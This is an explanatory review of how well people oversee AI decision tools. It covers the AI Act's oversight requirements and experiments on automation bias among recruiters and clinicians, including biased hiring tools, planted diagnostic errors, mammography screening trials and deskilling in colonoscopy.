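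An overseer can catch a system's mistake if she has information that the system lacks. This may be a fact about the case that is missing from the system's input. A clinician may know that a scar on the patient's lung came from an old operation, a recruiter that a gap in a CV was parental leave, and a teacher that her class studied a different edition of the novel. The information may also be about the system itself, for example that it does badly on images from older scanners. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act include interpreting a system's output but do not mention its input, which can be just as important to understand.

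The overseer's judgement also has to be independent enough to serve as a check, because an overseer whose judgement is shaped by the machine may have the right knowledge and never use it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a machine from people who form it through the machine and could not have reached the same view without it. A radiologist who looks first at the area the software has marked is close to the second situation. Sterz and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which a judge who has seen a defendant's high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it.

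### Why one case cannot reveal bias

A recruiter who reads one rejected application may see that the rejection was a mistake. She cannot tell from it whether the tool treats women worse than men, because even a fair tool makes mistakes, and some of them affect women. This kind of bias is a difference between two rates, which she can only estimate from many cases.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then

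(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The first bracket comes from the 5% and 80% requirements. The second measures the random variation in the two groups. The divisor is the square of the gap between the groups, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, a recruiter with 40 applicants of each sex would see, on average, 20 men and 16 women selected. A fair tool that selected 45% of each group would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Most vacancies are more competitive. If 10% of men and 8% of women get through, she needs more than 3,200 applicants of each sex to detect the difference reliably. She also needs to know each applicant's sex, which CVs do not always include.

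She can learn a little from a single application by changing the name on it and running the tool again. If the score changes, the name made a difference for that applicant, but she still doesn't know how often this happens.

Even with enough data, detecting unfairness requires a choice of standard, as Langer and colleagues stress. One standard is that the tool should select men and women at the same rate. Another is that it should select equally qualified men and women at the same rate. If the two groups of applicants differ in their qualifications, a tool can meet one standard and fail the other, so two conscientious overseers may look at the same figures and disagree. Someone has to choose the standard before the monitoring starts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the person who can see enough cases to detect unfairness may not be the one who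 reviews individual outputs.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

An overseer must both detect an error and act on it. Sterz and colleagues hold that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- *Causal power*: she can change the system's operation or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, nor does a right to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default.
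- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. A person may lose this through exhaustion, or because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the other three and use them to override high rankings of applicants of colour.

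Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given job requires. They do not list competence separately, because a competent person is more likely to gain the knowledge she needs, stay in control and use her powers well.

In signal detection terms, knowledge mainly raises an overseer's sensitivity, which is her ability to tell the system's errors from its correct outputs. Her intentions mainly move her threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she flags an error. Lapses of self-control can cause even the best-informed overseer to miss more errors. If she lacks causal power, her overrides have no effect on the outcome.

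Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14(4) of the AI Act reflects three of these conditions, causal power, knowledge and self-control, but contains very little about intentions, since the law mostly regulates what people do. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, lists several assumptions that it considers wrong, including that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and will have fitting intentions (EDPS, 2025).

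### The teacher, the recruiter and the clinician

A teacher who can change a mark before it counts has causal power over that mark. How well she can know that the tool is wrong depends on the subject. In mathematics, she can recognise that an unusual solution is correct and be almost certain that the tool was wrong to reject it. Experienced teachers often disagree by a few marks on an essay, so a difference between her mark and the tool's is much weaker evidence of a mistake. Self-control becomes harder with every script she checks in an evening. If she also wants her own pupils to do well, she will probably question harsh marks more readily than generous ones.

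The recruiter is in the weakest position. She has no causal power over applicants whom a filter removes before she sees them. She rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job, so she has few chances to discover the tool's mistakes. Her intentions may also conflict. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager's job is to invite only the best candidates, but as overseer she has to reduce unfairness, which may require inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Knowing the job well does help her spot a relevant career that the tool missed.

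Professional knowledge is most clearly an advantage for the clinician, because an error can be seen in a single patient and medical training helps her recognise it. Sterz and colleagues expect physicians with substantial expertise in a disease to be better than less expert physicians at telling when a system's diagnosis is wrong. The clinician can also gather more evidence by questioning the patient or ordering another test. The correct diagnosis often becomes known later, and a biopsy, for example, may show whether she or the software was right.

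Training does not protect a radiologist from every error. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, who included radiologists, in how much the rarity of a target shifted their decision thresholds. Twenty years of practice may help a radiologist see that the "tumour" the software has marked is a scar, but she can learn how often the software misses tumours in women under forty only from the manufacturer or her hospital's records.

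## Do recruiters correct a biased hiring tool?

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested how 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy make decisions with software that discriminates. Half worked in human resources and half in banking. They rejected almost half of the software's strongest recommendations, but those warned that their tool might discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair tool. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

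### A tool that came with a warning

To get job applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They trained software to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, among other things, and graded men and Germans higher, while the "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The bankers had a parallel task, choosing whom to trust with a loan.

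Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. 460 professionals decided without a tool, 474 had the fair tool and 477 had the generic one. The tools graded each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and assured the other users that theirs would not. Both groups also saw a table of their tool's preferences, according to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals therefore did not have to discover the bias themselves, which a single reviewer can hardly do from a few cases. A real recruiter might find a similar warning in the provider's instructions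 for use.

The warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed both tools equally and afterwards rated them equally fair. When a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because both tools had so little influence, the warning may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

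The tools changed who got chosen. Professionals without a tool slightly favoured women, choosing the woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. For comparison, one step up in interview score raised an applicant's chances by about 3 percentage points. Only the HR staff showed this preference, not the bankers. It disappeared with the fair tool. According to the conference paper, the generic tool turned it into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report show this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones.

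The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues' estimates for professionals without a tool imply that Germans chose the German applicant in about 56% of pairs with one German and one Italian, while Italians hardly distinguished between the two nationalities. The generic tool made both groups less likely to choose Italian applicants, with a larger effect on the Italian professionals. The fair tool did not change the Germans' preference. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that the fair tool reduced gender bias because it gave no grade for gender. But it gave no grade for nationality either, so this does not explain why only gender bias shrank.

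The HR staff had a small financial reason to follow the generic tool, which was discriminatory, because the researchers paid them according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved. Applicants chosen without a tool had solved 59 on average, and those chosen with either tool had solved 60, which is no better than picking at random. The applicants recommended by the generic tool had solved 65, and those recommended by the fair tool 61. This difference may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the software. Even if it is accurate, following the generic tool would have earned a recruiter only about €0.84 more, on top of average earnings of €6.

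The professionals had little reason to think hard about any one pair, because little money was at stake and there was no risk of a complaint or a bad hire. Their experience was also of little use, because knowing what makes a good accountant or nurse does not help to guess who is quick at arithmetic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well recruiters recognise a bad recommendation, but better evidence about whether a warning of discrimination is enough to put them off a tool.

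### Whose interests the professionals served

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, and seven people took part in group workshops. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One who worked in finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination.

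They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. They trusted AI to process data but thought they were better at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities. In the workshops, HR staff criticised the experiment. They considered the interview the most important part of hiring, saw little use for an applicant's income and wanted a CV.

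Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these views are, but their views suggest one reason why the warning had so little effect. The professionals were warned that the tool might discriminate, but not told what their employer would want them to do about it. Someone who puts the company's interests first may treat discrimination as a matter for management, especially if the tool seems to find good workers. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the team behind the study, recommends guidelines on when and how to override the tool, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

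### Following a tool's racial preferences

People followed a biased tool much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 participants were not professional recruiters. The researchers found them through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. Asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing staff, participants most often said "a small amount".

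Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard the answers of people who were not paying attention. The 16 occupations ranged from well-paid, such as nurse practitioner, to poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

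Each participant completed one round without advice, then three with a simulated AI tool that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased tool favoured white candidates at the rates found in three real language models, or reversed those rates. The severely biased tool recommended candidates from only one group. Participants were not warned about the bias and believed the study was about whether AI makes similar choices to people and saves them time.

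There were three places for two pairs of qualified candidates, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often the tool favoured the white candidates and how often participants gave them two places.

| Tool | Well-paid jobs: tool | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: tool | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
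| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without a tool, or with a neutral one, participants showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased tool, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted only severe bias, and even then they favoured the same group as the tool in 85% to 91% of cases.

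When the tool was severely biased towards white candidates for well-paid jobs, white candidates got two of the three interview places in 90% of rounds and one place in the rest. The 90% is the share of rounds, not the share of interviewees who were white. Each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, which is still a large gap between people with similar qualifications.

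The four candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by following the tool. The experiment shows that people follow a biased tool when the decision is close, but it does not show that they would pass over a clearly better candidate to do so. Close decisions are common in recruitment, however, so a tool that affects only those could still change whom a large employer interviews.

A low opinion of the tool only partly protected people from its bias. Participants who called its advice unimportant hardly changed their choices when it followed a familiar stereotype, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for poorly paid ones. When the severe bias ran the other way, their choices shifted by 49 percentage points on average. They may have recognised only the familiar bias. This analysis was exploratory, so the result is tentative and needs further research.

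The experiment also included an implicit association test, which measured how quickly participants linked races with ideas such as high or low status. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. For example, they were about 13% more likely to favour Black candidates over white ones for well-paid jobs.

The University of Washington suggests in its own account that companies could use such tests in hiring training, but the evidence for this is thin. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how choices differed between well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but no individual comparison was significant. The effect was also averaged over all rounds, including those without AI advice, so it does not show that the test helped people resist a biased tool. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices.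 If the effect is real, a reminder about stereotypes just before the task may be enough to explain it.

The American participants may have followed their tool more closely than the European professionals for many reasons. They were not specialists, had to read full CVs in a hurry, and received no warning. The Europeans saw a short table of characteristics, and the researchers had asked them to state their own preferences before they began. The two experiments also measured agreement differently. They do not show that professional experience protects recruiters from biased advice, especially since hiring experience made no clear difference within the American group.

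### When a better tool makes recruiters less careful

An older experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by the Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, did use professional recruiters. Each of the 181 recruiters reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. Some received no AI advice, while others had a tool that they knew was perfect, good or less good. Dell'Acqua used data on real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and asked the recruiters to judge them only on their mathematical ability, so that there was a correct answer to compare with.

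Recruiters with better tools judged the applications less accurately than those with weaker tools. They spent less time on each one and were more likely to accept the tool's choice automatically. Recruiters with weaker tools put in more effort and learned to work with them better over time.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A recruiter can accept what the tool suggests or make the effort to check the candidate herself, which in the model always leads to the right decision. Let *C* be the cost of that effort, measured against the value of a correct decision. If the tool leads her to believe that the candidate is good with probability *p*, she checks only when

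*C* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *C*

Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the tool's signal puts the probability at 70%, she reads the application carefully, but at 93% she accepts the candidate unchecked and will be wrong 7% of the time. A more precise tool produces more probabilities near 0% or 100%, so she checks fewer candidates and can make more mistakes overall. She makes no mistakes with a useless tool, because she checks everyone, or with a perfect tool, because it is always right.

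Real recruiters make mistakes even when they try hard, so the model exaggerates the benefit of checking. The experiment measured accuracy, not discrimination, but its result matters for biased tools too, because a tool can be accurate overall and still treat one group unfairly. If a recruiter stops reading applications closely because the tool is generally accurate, she is less likely to notice the candidates it misjudges.

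The result depended mainly on the experienced recruiters. They were more likely to use their own judgment, which helped them improve on a weak tool's advice. With better tools they did worse than their inexperienced colleagues, and with a perfect tool they were wrong whenever they departed from its advice.

### Recruiters at work in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of ordinary recruitment, gives a more favourable picture. It analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter first saw a list of candidates from an AI tool. Recruiters could work through the list and then search the CV database for more candidates, or skip the list and search immediately.

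Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing the rates at which the tool or the recruiters selected qualified women and men. The tool's lists were the least fair. Recruiters who searched by hand produced fairer lists, and recruiters who looked at the tool's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the fairest.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they could not have deliberately contacted women and men at equal rates. They must have improved the balance by judging CVs differently from the tool. This suggests that a recruiter can reduce a tool's bias without detecting it if she applies her own criteria. It also helps that she can search the whole database, not only the tool's shortlist.

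The study cannot show that oversight caused the whole improvement. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in each group may have differed from the start. The researchers also had to infer the gender of about 36% of the people in the database and did not know it for another 23%. Jobindex does not learn whom companies hire, so the results end when recruiters contact candidates. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex, which developed the tool. Still, the study observed recruiters doing their normal jobs on real vacancies.

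### How one group can both follow and reject a tool

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their study showed algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement) rather than automation bias. Yet the generic tool also moved the professionals' choices against Italians, as over-reliance on a biased tool would. The two findings are compatible, because a tool can slightly influence every decision even if people still follow their own preferences in many of them.

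Suppose recruiters choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates, each with one man and one woman. Half of the recruiters lean towards women and choose the woman in 60% of pairs. The other half lean towards men and choose her in 40%, so women get half of the jobs overall. The employer then introduces a tool that always recommends the man, and every recruiter becomes 5 percentage points less likely to choose the woman. The rates fall to 55% and 35%, and women's share of the jobs falls to 45%.

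The tool made the outcome less fair, so the recruiters relied on it too much, even though they rejected 45% of its recommendations. Recruiters who leaned towards women rejected its advice more often than those who leaned towards men, although the tool influenced both groups equally. Someone who counted only overrides would think the recruiters were fairly independent and would miss the tool's effect on how many women they hired.

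The European results fit this pattern. The professionals' stated preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with either tool as without one. They agreed more often with a tool whose recommendations matched their preferences, but this alone does not show that they used overrides to discriminate deliberately. They may have kept their own preferences and been influenced slightly by the tool's recommendations.

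Recruiters correct a biased tool only if they reject its biased recommendations more often than its fair ones, so that their hit rate is above their false alarm rate. The European professionals rejected advice from the discriminatory tool and the fair tool about equally often, so their many overrides did not correct the bias. An employer therefore cannot judge oversight by the number of overrides alone, and also has to compare the people the tool recommended with the people its recruiters chose, as Kaya and Bogers did in Denmark.

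## Do clinicians correct wrong AI advice?

Doctors often follow wrong AI advice, even after training in how to check it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

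### Planted errors

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but were free to ignore the recommendations. Half of the doctors received them unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot.

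Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Participants given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three error-free cases, the planted errors lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points on the other three.

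No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the gap came from harm by bad advice and how much from help by good advice. It also cannot show that the training was useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, that every participant had taken the course and that untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

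*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study of British breast screening by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compared readers' work with and without software assistance. Ten people who read mammograms for the National Health Service, half of whom had at least 14 years of experience, first examined 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later, they examined the same cases with commercial software that marks suspicious areas.

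When the software missed a cancer on a mammogram, the readers usually missed it too. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. All the readers had worked unaided first, so any memory of the cases should have helped them the second time. A likely reason is that they spent less time looking at the cancers the software had left unmarked, as reported in AuntMinnie's radiology news article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

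The readers coped much better with false alarms. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), they looked only briefly at healthy tissue that the software had marked, but correctly dismissed most of the marks. A mark shows the reader where to look, so she can check it in seconds, whereas if there is no mark she has to search the whole image as carefully as she would alone.

The study was small, and the researchers chose the cases so that errors were far more common than in ordinary screening, but other experiments have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when researchers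 had told them that the system was unreliable. A warning had not helped the recruiters in Germany and Italy either.

### How far experience helps

The best-known experiment on the effect of experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

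A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a natural widening of an artery, as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). The table compares the two studies.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
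|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

A radiologist who rated a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion must have overridden it, so the second column of percentages gives a minimum for the hit rate. The most experienced group overrode at least 45.5% of the wrong suggestions. The true rate may be higher, because some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion but chosen another wrong rating.

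Experience protected readers partly in the first study and completely in the second. This may be because the brain software marked a spot that an expert could inspect and recognise as harmless, while the mammography tool gave a finished assessment. The second study is also very small, with each percentage based on only 30 readings. The British readers were experienced, yet they still overlooked unmarked cancers. Experience seems to help more with dismissing false marks than with finding what the software has missed.

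The problem may have less to do with AI than with advice in general. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Explanations might help clinicians notice wrong advice, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that AI systems that give reasons can gain clinicians' trust even when their recommendations are incorrect. In signal detection terms, such an explanation raises the clinician's threshold for rejecting advice without improving her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong advice from right. As Sánchez notes, many explanations are also approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction,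 so they may not reflect how the system reached its result.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence from screening programmes is much more favourable. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled about 106,000 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

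Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The main question was whether the AI group would have more *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists with AI found the extra cancers without calling back more healthy women.

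ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. But a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). What the trial established is that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, while it found more cancers with less work.

Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found by those without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, many of the additional ones were probably either tumours that the control group's next screening would reveal, or slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis of such slow-growing cancers, or deaths from breast cancer. It also covered only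 one country, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

Results from larger studies of routine practice look similar. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists detected 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they called back slightly fewer women when they used AI. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a rise in detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. Neither study assigned women to AI at random.

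MASAI compared two ways of organising the work and did not test how often radiologists corrected the software. A radiologist using the software can find more cancers than she would alone because it detects some that she overlooks, even if she rarely catches its mistakes.

The Swedish and British results can both be true. Suppose the software misses one cancer in ten, and a reader's sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British study. Out of every 100 cancers, she then misses about 3 that she would have found alone. She still finds more cancers overall if the software raises her sensitivity on the other 90 by more than about 3.6 points. Patients then benefit on the whole, but a woman whose cancer the software missed is less likely to have it found than if the reader had worked unaided, and she is the patient human oversight is supposed to protect.

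### When the software checks the clinician

In a trial at 16 primary care clinics around Nairobi, Kenya, an AI checked clinicians' work instead of clinicians checking the AI's. The clinicians were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. As they typed notes into an electronic record, the language model GPT-4o read the notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning that it had found a critical problem. The officers could follow the advice or ignore it.

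In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. Officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, and their notes were more complete.

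Their patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated fewer failures in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

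The same trial shows how clinicians respond to advice that is mostly right. A panel of family doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice as wholly or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. They considered it at least somewhat unsafe in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 634 of those, the panel had rated the advice as wholly or mostly appropriate, since only 82 of the 1,000 alerts received a lower rating.

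Doctors in Pakistan accepted too much bad advice, while clinical officers in Kenya rejected too much good advice. One difference is that the Kenyan officers had already examined the patient and written something down before they received the model's advice, so they had their own judgement to defend. That may protect clinicians from wrong suggestions, but it can also make them slow to accept correct ones. The trial did not test this explanation, and lack of time, missing drugs or the patient's wishes may account for some of the rejections.

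### Why the results differ

An American trial found that doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice in open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without GPT-4, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct answers that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations.

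*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later, somewhat more encouraging randomised trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks when information arrived in stages.

Sánchez hypothesizes that the nature of the task explains part of the contrast with screening. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to go through much of the reasoning herself, and by then the proposal is of little use to her. This hypothesis fits most of the results, including how easily British readers dismissed false marks. It also suggests why the missed cancers were so harmful, since the readers had no mark to check in those cases.

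How people and software divide the work also matters. MASAI used the software partly to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, which did not require anyone to accept or reject its advice. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so an area it left unmarked could not lead them to drop a suspicion. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement performed better than ordinary double reading.

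Finally, experiments with planted errors differ from real practice. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and for half of the cases seen by the group given flawed advice in the Pakistan study. Systems in clinical use are wrong much less often, so bad advice has fewer chances to do harm. But clinicians may be less alert to errors they seldom see, as baggage screeners are to rare weapons, and they have less time to question advice in a busy clinic than in a test. Doctors may, though, take more care over a real patient than over a written case. These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but their percentages don't estimate how often it does so in a hospital.

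### Losing the skill to check

An overseer who relies on software every day may become worse at the task she is supposed to check. The only direct evidence Sánchez found is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

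Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised. After a centre adopted the software, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from earlier patients, and the season or other changes at the centres may also have affected the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts. The detection rate may have fallen because the doctors searched less thoroughly, rather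 than because they had lost a skill.

The British mammogram readers illustrate that distinction. Working unaided, they found most of the cancers that the software left unmarked. Six weeks later, using the software, they missed most of the same cancers. They evidently had the skill to find them but did not use it when the software was on.

For most patients, the gain from the software may well outweigh any such loss. The loss matters when the software misses something or when the hospital has to suspend it because it may be unsafe.

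### When the system does better alone

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people alone did better than AI alone, the two together did better than people alone. But when AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026). A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors and AI together did not beat medical AI alone. This is to be expected when a system is very accurate, because doctors have few errors to correct and many chances to override correct advice.

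In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to become better than doctors with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine, such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment. They also argue that a doctor who stays in the process to correct errors will probably introduce some. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

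In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty specialists in internal medicine did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care. One eye-screening system already detects diabetic retinal disease without a specialist checking its results. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone was not inferior to two radiologists at detecting breast cancer.

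Two of the essay's four writers have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company in the field, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The writers acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal or superior to AI. But the models have improved since many of these studies. GPT-4, now several generations old, already outscored the doctors by a wide margin when Goh and colleagues tested it.

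John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His example concerns what patients want and doesn't show whether a doctor makes the treatment more accurate.

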